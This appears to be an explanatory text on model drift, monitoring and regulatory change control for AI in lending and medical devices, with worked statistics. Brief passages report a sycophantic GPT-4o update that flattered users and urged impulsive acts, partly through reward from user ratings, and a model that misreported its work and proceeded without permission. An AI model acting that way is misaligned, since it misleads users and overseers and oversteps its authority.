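P(x) describes how common each kind of applicant is, and P(y|x) is the probability that an applicant of a given kind will default. The radiology article *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* calls a change in P(x) covariate shift and a change in P(y|x) concept drift. Its example of covariate shift is a rise in a population's average age. Its examples of concept drift include a new diagnostic protocol, which changes what radiologists count as a sign of disease.

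Covariate shift can lower a model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy for each kind of applicant stays the same, because applicants for whom it is less accurate, such as seasonal workers, may become more common.

The article also describes prior probability shift, a change in how common each outcome is, such as when an epidemic spreads. This usually changes P(y|x). Suppose a model correctly gives a 20% chance of disease for a certain shadow on an X-ray when 5% of patients have the disease. If that share doubles to 10% and the disease looks the same on X-rays, the correct figure by Bayes' rule rises to about 35%, but the model will still give 20%.

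Other changes come from the system's own decisions, or from the people who maintain it:

| Change | Example at the lender | Do the model's parameters change? | Does comparing old and new inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs shift | More applicants come from a price-comparison website | No | Usually |
| Relation of inputs to outcomes shifts | The same kinds of people default more often in a recession | No | No |
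| Decisions alter later data | Refused applicants leave no repayment record | Only when the lender retrains | Sometimes |
| Owner retrains | The lender adds last year's loans | Yes | No |
| Supplier makes a change | The agent's supplier replaces the model or its server software | Sometimes | No |
| Agent gains memory or tools | The agent keeps notes on past cases | No | No |

### The population stability index

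Lenders often check for shifts in the inputs with the population stability index, or PSI. At validation, the lender divides applicants into bands by one variable, such as income or the model's score, and records the expected share in each band, eᵢ. Later, it calculates the actual shares, aᵢ, using the same bands:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose that half of the applicants earned less than £25,000 at validation and half earned more, and that the shares are now 70% and 30%. Then

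PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a minor shift, one between 0.1 and 0.25 a shift that deserves a closer look, and anything higher a major shift. But PSI also depends on sample size. With ten bands and a large validation sample, 100 new applicants would give a PSI of about 0.09 on average even if nothing had changed, while 10,000 would give about 0.0009.

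Checking one variable at a time can miss a change in how the variables combine. Suppose that at validation half the applicants had both a short contract and an irregular income, and the other half had neither. Among new applicants, half have only a short contract and half have only an irregular income. Each feature still occurs in 50% of applicants, so both indices are zero, even though no new applicant has a combination of features that was present at validation.

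A more serious limitation is that the formula does not include outcomes, so it cannot detect a change in P(y|x). Suppose hotels start to close earlier each autumn. The same seasonal workers apply, with the same contracts and stated incomes, but 6% of them default instead of 3%. The PSI is zero for every input and for the model's score, because the same inputs produce the same scores. The lender now loses an average of £110 on each £10,000 loan to these workers. The index can also raise a false alarm, for example if an advertisement attracts many more applicants whose outcomes the model already predicts well.

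### Outcomes that arrive late or never

To detect concept drift directly, the lender has to compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose it makes 500 loans a month to seasonal workers and their default rate doubles, raising the expected number of defaults from each month's loans from 15 to 30. Chance would rarely produce such a large increase, but the lender has to wait two years for the full count. If only a tenth of defaults happen in the first three months, it will have seen about three defaults from the first month's loans by then, instead of the one or two it expected. That difference proves very little, and every further month of lending costs the lender another £55,000.

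Missed first payments give an earlier warning, but they are only a proxy for default. The relationship between the two can also change, for instance if the lender starts to offer payment holidays.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so if its model wrongly refuses everyone in some group, it collects no repayment records that could correct the model. The records can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 seasonal workers apply for loans. 200 have savings and would default at a rate of 2%, and 800 have none and would default at a rate of 10%. Staff read the bank statements and approve only the 200, but do not enter the savings in the database. The lender's records then show 200 loans to seasonal workers and four defaults. A model retrained on these records would estimate seasonal workers' default risk at 2%. If the lender relied on that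 estimate and approved all 1,000, it should expect 84 defaults.

One remedy is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If 10% of them default, the lender loses an average of £350 per loan, so 100 such loans would cost about £35,000. They would give a rough estimate of the default rate, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

Hospitals face a similar problem when a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff treat the patient in time to prevent it. The record then shows a prediction that did not come true, so the model appears less accurate even though its warning helped. Retraining on such records could cause the model to stop giving the warning.

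### Evidence on ageing models

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how models age. They trained four common kinds of model, from a linear model to a neural network, on each of 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, share prices and waiting times at hospital clinics. For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training the model on a year of data and testing it on data from a later date. They then divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training.

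Errors grew as the model aged in 91% of the model-dataset pairs, sometimes suddenly. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons, even where the data showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

Vela and colleagues chose datasets in which the predicted quantity never changed abruptly, but they went too far in concluding that ageing is separate from drift in the data. The average error of a fixed model depends only on its parameters and on P(x, y), so if the error really rises, the distribution must have changed, perhaps in a way that is hard to see in a chart. Their results are better evidence that the same drift can severely degrade one model and hardly affect another. The 91% may also be somewhat inflated, because 11 of the datasets were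 share prices. If a share doubles in price, the same percentage error produces four times the squared error.

Their hospital data also show why a model's explanation can go out of date. They fitted a linear model of waiting times to data from successive three-month periods. Depending on the period, a patient's age or gender could raise the predicted wait, lower it or make no difference. A validator who approved the model because its coefficients looked sensible in one period might have rejected it in another.

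Vela and colleagues point out that regular retraining, the obvious remedy, requires a reliable trigger, a robust automatic procedure and constant access to recent outcomes. A temperature forecaster can check tomorrow's prediction within a day, but the lender's latest complete outcomes are for loans it made two years ago. Training on more history helps the model learn rare events and seasonal patterns, but it also adds records from conditions that no longer hold. Each retraining also produces a different model, which the lender has to validate.

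### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A lender that rents a language model also has to deal with changes the provider makes to it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called nearly every number composite, which was right for half of them. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

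The first version of the paper had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither was really working out whether a number was prime. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the original paper offered no evidence of lost ability.

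The 84.0% comes from the revised paper, which includes composite numbers. A model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50% on that test, so the result seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The likely explanation is that the revised test was easier. Narayanan and Kapoor used composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 82% of the composites in their range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could recognise many of these when it wrote out its steps. The June version did worse on such questions with the same prompt, but a different prompt might have recovered the lost accuracy.

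The programming test is the clearest case of changed behaviour. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. The test had only 50 problems, but both changes are large. The June version would have worked better for a programmer who copied the code by hand, but would have failed for a company whose software ran the output automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that for such a company a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability.

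Random variation between runs does not explain these results. Chen and colleagues put about 1,500 opinion survey questions to GPT-3.5. Between the March and June versions, 27% of its answers changed, compared with 2.8% when they ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice. But the size of such changes depends heavily on the task. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts that *ChatLog* (2023) reported for ChatGPT on 21 standard benchmarks were below 5%.

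### Two incidents in 2025

Suppliers have described how such changes go undetected in their tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

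The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to rely on these results. User approval had become part of both the training reward and the release test, so the test was badly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people too much. OpenAI began to restore the old version on 28 April, which took about a day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a company that built a product on ChatGPT would have had little reason to test again that weekend.

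Anthropic's incident later that year did not involve retraining. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run Claude:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.
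- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed an old workaround that they thought was no longer necessary. It had been hiding a deeper fault, which sometimes made the software drop the most probable token.

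The last fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, recorded the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault would have been hard to find. If it cut the success rate from 90% to 60% on the requests it affected, the overall rate would have fallen by only 0.24 percentage points when 0.8% of requests were affected. A test of 500 requests, with a standard error of 1.3 points, could not have detected this. Some users had a much worse experience than average, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30%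 of users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

Customers can run their own check. The lender could keep a fixed set of past applications with known answers and submit them to the agent every day. Because the inputs never change, a shift in the answers must come from the system or from random variation, which the lender can measure by repeating the test on one version. This lets the lender detect changes on the supplier's side without waiting for outcomes. It doesn't detect changes in the applicants or the economy, so the lender still needs the PSI and the comparison with actual defaults.

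Manoles (2026), in *Managing AI models' opacity and risk management challenges*, asks how a bank can monitor for drift when the supplier might update the model without notice. Even with notice, updates can come too quickly for a full validation, which takes much longer than a daily check. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a four-point improvement on the company's general index within a week. If checking 2,995 applications takes about 1,000 hours, the lender would need 25 full-time staff to finish in that week.

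### Memory, instructions and tools

An agent can change while the underlying model and servers stay the same, because its behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and what it retains from earlier steps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in March and April 2026. First, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Then it tried to save computation by clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. But a bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Finally, a new instruction to keep answers short contributed to worse code, and one evaluation later measured a 3% drop.

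The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the instruction to keep answers short had gone through weeks of internal testing. None of the three changes affected customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so a validator who tested only the model would have found nothing wrong. Customers of the agent noticed the problems, and Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

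Changing memory settings can also improve performance substantially. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. The model's score tripled, with no change to its parameters, when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories instead of losing them.

Suppose the lender's agent keeps notes from one application to the next. It reads one customer's unusual bank statement, which gives annual totals, and wrongly records that the bank always reports income this way. It may then divide every later customer's income by 12. Two initially identical copies of the agent will also differ after a month if they have handled different applications. A new tool may make errors more severe without making them more frequent. For example, if the agent can now send letters itself, a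 mistake that a colleague would have caught in a draft reaches the applicant. The lender's validation file therefore has to record the agent's memory contents, tools and permissions, as well as the model version.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still introduce errors in cases the old version got right. The model uses the same parameters for every case, so a change that corrects one answer can alter others. Ordinary training also aims to lower the average error, with no special weight on cases the old version got right. Software engineers call each new error of this kind a regression, a term unrelated to logistic regression.

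Suppose the old version of the lender's agent made 500 mistakes in 10,000 applications and the new one makes 400. The new version might have fixed 100 mistakes and made no new ones, or fixed all 500 and made 400 new ones. The error rate is 4% either way. In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On visual puzzles, its score rose by about two points, yet the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved.

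Regressions matter because people have adapted to the old mistakes. Suppose 300 of the old agent's 500 mistakes involved joint accounts, so the lender has staff check every joint account. If they catch all 300, the other 200 reach customers. The new agent makes only 50 mistakes on joint accounts, but it makes 350 elsewhere, where nobody is checking. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%, yet the number of mistakes that reach customers has risen from 200 to 350.

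When comparing the two versions, the lender should therefore look at every case that got worse as well as the difference in scores. It should also keep a permanent set of test cases in which a mistake would be serious. These checks will still miss rare regressions. One that affects 1 in 1,000 applications has a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 test cases.

A supplier may also find that an update is better in one respect and worse in another. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued without asking the user's permission. The lender would be worse off with an agent that finished more applications but misreported which documents it had checked.

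The lender could refuse updates and stay on the version it has validated. This avoids regressions until the supplier retires that version. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept old versions of its models running for only a few months in 2023. Refusing updates also leaves the old version's mistakes in place and does nothing about changes in the applicants.

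## Approving changes to a system already in use

Approval usually covers one fixed version of a product. If the owner never updates that version, its errors may grow as conditions change, but if the owner updates it freely, the evidence behind the approval no longer applies to the product in use. Reapproving every update would avoid both problems, but a review may take longer than the interval between updates. Regulators have therefore looked for ways to approve some changes in advance.

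### Locked and continuously learning systems

A locked model keeps the same parameters until someone deliberately replaces them, while a continuously learning model adjusts its parameters as new data arrive. The lender's default model is locked. It would be continuously learning if each day's repayments and defaults changed its parameters overnight without anyone checking the result.

Continuous learning lets a model adapt quickly to changes, but it means validators have no fixed version to test. Copies of the model also diverge. If a heart monitor learns from each hospital's own patients, 100 hospitals will soon have 100 different monitors, and a test at one hospital will be little evidence of how the others perform. Bad data can also do harm before anyone notices, for example if the monitor learns from a faulty sensor that low readings are normal.

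Most developers retrain a separate copy of the model, test it and release it as a new locked version. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its rules on planned changes in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. An agent built on a locked model can still change through its memory, instructions and tools.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

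The FDA generally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed an alternative for AI in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, stating which later changes it may make without new approval and how it will test each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail the three parts such a plan should contain, and the current edition, issued in August 2025, keeps them.

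The plan begins with a description of modifications. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to make changes, whether they will reach every device or only those at some sites, and whether software will apply them automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests manufacturers set firm limits on them.

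The modification protocol then describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer has to keep test data separate from training data and set the pass marks in advance. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If it compared each version only with the one before and allowed a drop of 3 percentage points each time, five updates could reduce a score from 90% to 75% without failing a test.

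The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain its model and to support a new X-ray machine. Each change might be safe alone, but the retrained model might perform poorly on the new machine's higher-contrast images.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new submission. If it sells the changed device without one, the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

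### A worked example

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it leaves unflagged. The FDA's example uses letters instead of numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the original device has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. Its plan might include these entries:

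| Question | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| What may change? | The parameters, through retraining; the network's design and purpose stay the same |
| On what data? | New X-rays of adult inpatients from ten hospitals, each labelled by two radiologists |
| What is the test? | 2,000 X-rays from five other hospitals, 400 of them with misplaced tubes, which the training team cannot see |
| What is the pass mark? | The 95% confidence intervals must lie entirely above 85% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity |
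| What happens on failure? | The manufacturer records the failure and keeps the current version |
| What happens after release? | The manufacturer tells users, updates the label and monitors missed tubes |

Suppose the retrained version flags 360 of the 400 misplaced tubes, or 90%. The standard error is 1.5 points, so the interval runs from about 87.1% to 92.9%, and the version passes on sensitivity. If it leaves 89% of the other 1,600 images unflagged, the interval for specificity starts at about 87.5%, so it passes on that measure too. The plan accepts a small loss of specificity in return for finding more misplaced tubes.

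If the test had included only 100 misplaced tubes, the same 90% result would have failed, because the interval would have started at 84.1%. A version that flagged 352 of 400 (88%) would also fail, because its interval would start at 84.8%. That version may well be better than the original, but the manufacturer would not have shown this to the standard it agreed to.

The manufacturer cannot keep repeating the test until a version passes. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing one test, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The FDA allows a retest only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A corrupted image file might qualify.

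In the FDA's example, the manufacturer retrains the model on the same images to detect a collapsed lung. The model does this as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but the manufacturer still needs to make a new submission because the plan did not include this function.

### An update to a lung-scan device

Fibresolve is software that reads CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its manufacturer, IMVARIA, updated it under a plan of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study in which IMVARIA took part, compared the two versions. The update went well beyond retraining by adding a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. It kept the old version for patients without those measurements.

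The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the new version passed easily. The published figures imply that the update corrected errors for eight patients and introduced errors for two. This is reasonable evidence that the update did no great damage, but only weak evidence that it improved the system.

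The pass mark was generous. The old version had found 34 of the 83 patients with the disease, and a loss of 10 percentage points would mean finding about eight fewer. In a large enough test, a version nearly this much worse could have passed. Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise. But if IMVARIA returns to these 300 patients for every update, it may gradually select changes that happen to suit them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not replace a test on new patients.

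### How many devices have plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 72% of those plans publicly mentioned a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues conclude that something still discourages manufacturers from using these plans, but do not identify it.

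*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of devices up to April 2026, found 34 AI devices with such plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. The reviewers scored the public documentation for each plan out of 8, and the average was 5, with some plans scoring 0. No public summary described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain these details, but hospitals choosing between devices cannot see them.

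### Does advance approval weaken scrutiny?

Critics can object that a plan lets manufacturers judge their own changes, because the FDA does not see the test results before release. The FDA's experience gives this objection some support. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from premarket review. One reason, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that the FDA had put every application for one type of device on hold over several years, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants had won authorisation for similar products before, so even companies with a good record can evidently design poor tests.

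The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if an update made a device worse. The FDA disagreed, because the true diagnosis is often unknown when the radiologist sees the device's output. A radiologist reading a mammogram may need a biopsy to find out whether the device was right.

Yet in the same decision the FDA recommended change control plans to manufacturers. The two positions are consistent because the FDA reviews a plan's test method and pass marks before the manufacturer has any results, so the manufacturer cannot later switch to a measure that makes the results look better. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, adds that without such plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. If a new submission costs too much, a manufacturer may leave a known fault in place.

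This reply is convincing for narrow changes with a clear right answer, such as retraining the feeding-tube software. It is less convincing for broad changes with a loose pass mark, or when nobody outside the company checks how it ran the test. Regulators could reduce this weakness by having an independent body hold the test images and requiring manufacturers to publish the results of each update.

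### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. Before releasing such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also manage risk throughout the system's life, revising its analysis as new evidence arrives.

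A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. It is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented do not count. If the lender served EU customers, it could retrain its model every quarter without a new assessment, as long as it had documented the plan and its limits in advance. Using the same model to approve mortgages would require a new assessment because it would alter the intended purpose.

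The exemption resembles the FDA's plans, but the Act gives much less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define its future changes, and that the Act's concept of substantial modification has no exact equivalent in EU medical-device law. An independent body assesses many medical devices, but credit-scoring providers assess their own systems, so no outsider has to approve their planned changes beforehand.

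The Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort future inputs. This rule would apply to a lending model that learned continuously from the repayment records of people it had approved. Providers of all high-risk systems must also collect and analyse performance data after release under a monitoring plan, and report serious incidents to the authorities.

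Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most systems released before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Owners therefore have a reason to avoid major improvements to an ageing system, since these could bring it under the Act.

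### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a more restrictive approach. Its March 2024 concept paper and November 2025 regulatory proposal address models that developers train offline and freeze before use. An aircraft may record data for later training, but its model does not learn in flight.

Retraining the model changes the aircraft's design, so the ordinary certification rules apply. The company classifies the change as minor or major according to its effect on airworthiness, and major changes get closer review. Every aircraft with the same approved version has the same parameters, so investigators can examine the model that was running during an incident.

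The conditions a model meets can change even when the model is frozen, so EASA's approach also requires developers to define the conditions in which it is meant to work. A camera system for finding runways might be approved only for daylight and a certain minimum visibility, with a monitor to warn the crew outside those limits. This works well for runways because their appearance changes slowly. It would work less well for the lender, because a recession can change how likely people are to default without making any individual application look unusual.

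### The gap for bought-in models

Both the FDA's plans and the EU exemption assume that whoever is responsible for a system knows about a change before making it. A company that builds on a language model rented from a provider may not know in advance when the provider changes the model. The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In August it asked for public comments on how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

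Banking rules are similarly unclear about what counts as a change to an AI model, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who also report that regulators disagree about models from outside suppliers. Japan's guideline accepts validation based on the best available information. The US guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how outputs respond to altered inputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter. It treats a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it, a standard that few large language models could meet.

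The lender can write its own definition of a change, based on what could alter the agent's decisions:

| Change | Who controls it? | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Supplier | Full validation before use |
| New server software or number format | Supplier, often without notice | Daily run of fixed test cases |
| New instructions | Lender | Fixed test cases and a fresh random sample |
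| New tool or permission | Lender | Tests of the worst action it makes possible |
| New template for refusal letters | Lender | Review of sample letters |

### Version pinning and regression suites

Suppliers often offer a model under a general name, which always points to the newest version, and a dated name, which points to one version. Version pinning means using the dated name, so the lender decides when to change versions. Pinning normally holds only the model constant, so the lender still needs its daily test to catch faults in the supplier's servers, such as those Anthropic had in August 2025.

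Before moving to a new version, the lender can run a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that the new version must handle correctly. The suite should include every serious mistake the lender has found. Because the agent is non-deterministic, one run of each case is not enough. If the new version fails a case on 10% of attempts, the chance of missing the problem is 90% with one run and about 35% with ten independent runs.

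The test suite becomes less informative if staff keep adjusting the agent's instructions until every case passes. The agent may then handle the bank statements in the suite well but similar new ones badly, so the lender also needs fresh cases.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits the damage from faults that even careful testing can miss. The lender can first run the new version in "shadow" mode, in which it processes real applications but its decisions have no effect. Staff compare its recommendations with the old version's and investigate the differences. The lender then lets the new version handle a small, randomly chosen share of applications, and increases the share if the results are good.

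Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a day, and the new version makes a serious mistake on 1% of them instead of 0.1%. An immediate full release would cause about 100 serious mistakes in ten days. If the new version handles only 5% of applications, it will process 500 in the same ten days and make about five serious mistakes. Staff could check all 500 and stop the release if they find three or more. This rule has about an 88% chance of stopping the worse version, and about a 1.4% chance of stopping a version that is as good as the old one.

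A staged release works only for mistakes that staff can recognise quickly. They can check within minutes whether the agent misread an income, but measuring loan defaults would take years, and the lender would have to use two versions throughout.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one performs badly. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether their plans need rollback criteria, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest requiring banks to be ready to stop using high-impact models quickly. The lender should decide before release what level of performance would trigger a rollback, because nobody has a reason to defend the new version yet.

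Restoring the old model may not restore the whole system. If the new version left a false note in the agent's memory, the old version may rely on it. The lender therefore needs saved copies of the memory, instructions and tool settings. It also needs a list of the applications the faulty version handled, because rollback does not correct the letters that version sent or the loans it made.

### When the supplier retires the pinned version

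Pinning and rollback both depend on the supplier keeping the old version available. If the supplier gave 60 days' notice that it would retire the lender's version, the 1,000 hours of checking needed for a full validation would occupy three full-time staff for the entire notice period. If the replacement failed validation near the end, the lender would have no validated agent when the supplier retired the old one.

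The lender can negotiate a longer notice period, or validate a second supplier's model before it needs one. It can also keep enough trained staff to process applications by hand, at least for a while. If the lender uses a model with downloadable parameters, it can run the same version on its own servers for as long as it likes, but it must maintain and secure those servers itself.

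## Accuracy and interpretability on tabular data

The lender needs much of its testing and monitoring because nobody can interpret its models. But a model that predicts loan defaults uses tabular data, which fit in a spreadsheet with one row per applicant and one column per fact, and several kinds of interpretable model can handle such data. With one of these, staff could again check the model part by part, though it might be less accurate.

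### The trade-off chart

The usual picture of this trade-off is a chart with explainability on one axis and performance on the other. Decision trees are at the explainable but weak end, deep networks at the accurate but opaque end, and other methods in between. The best-known version comes from a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) cites several later surveys that take the trade-off for granted.

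The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected in 2019 that the chart has no units on its axes and does not plot results from any dataset. A real comparison would also need up-to-date methods on both sides. If a researcher compares a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, the gap in accuracy may be due as much to 34 years of research as to the tree's interpretability.

Earlier evidence had cast doubt on the chart. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on what the model is used for.

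### Approximation error and estimation error

Let R(h) be the error of model h on new cases, and R* the lowest error that any model could achieve. Let h_H be the best model in a class H, and ĥ the model that training picks from that class. Then

R(ĥ) − R* = [R(h_H) − R*] + [R(ĥ) − R(h_H)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, caused by the limits of the class. The second is the estimation error, caused by training on a limited number of cases. If the interpretable models are a subset of a larger class, the best of them cannot beat the best model in the larger class, so the restriction cannot lower the approximation error. But it often lowers the estimation error, because fewer models are available to fit chance patterns in the training data.

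Suppose the lender knows ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes 1,024 combinations, all equally common. A full table stores a separate default rate for each combination. A simpler model stores a baseline and one adjustment per fact, or 11 numbers. If about 10% of borrowers default, each outcome has a variance of about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the squared estimation error is about 0.09 times the number of stored values divided by the number of loans. Suppose the simpler model misses interactions that typically shift the true rate by 3 percentage points, which gives it a squared approximation error of 0.03², or 0.0009.

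| Past loans | Total error of the full table | Total error of the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0092 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The simple model is better until the lender has about 101,000 loans. Modern complex methods limit estimation error, for example by averaging many models, so they usually do much better than the full table on small datasets. We therefore cannot tell from theory whether a simple or a complex model will do better on a particular dataset.

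### Rudin's argument

Rudin argued in the same 2019 article that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She considers post hoc explanations unreliable, and she denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate than black boxes when the columns of the data are meaningful. An analyst who can read a model can spot errors in the data, correct them and retrain the model. Over several rounds, this may produce a more accurate model than a black box trained once.

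One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about complex models in general, since COMPAS may itself be fairly simple and is a black box mainly because its workings are a trade secret.

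Rudin and five colleagues restated the general claim in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). They reported that most algorithms have similar accuracy on tabular data, and called the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model a false dichotomy.

### Why simple, accurate models may exist

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) offers a theoretical explanation based on the Rashomon set, which contains the models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. If the ratio is large, many different models work well, and a simple one is more likely to be among them.

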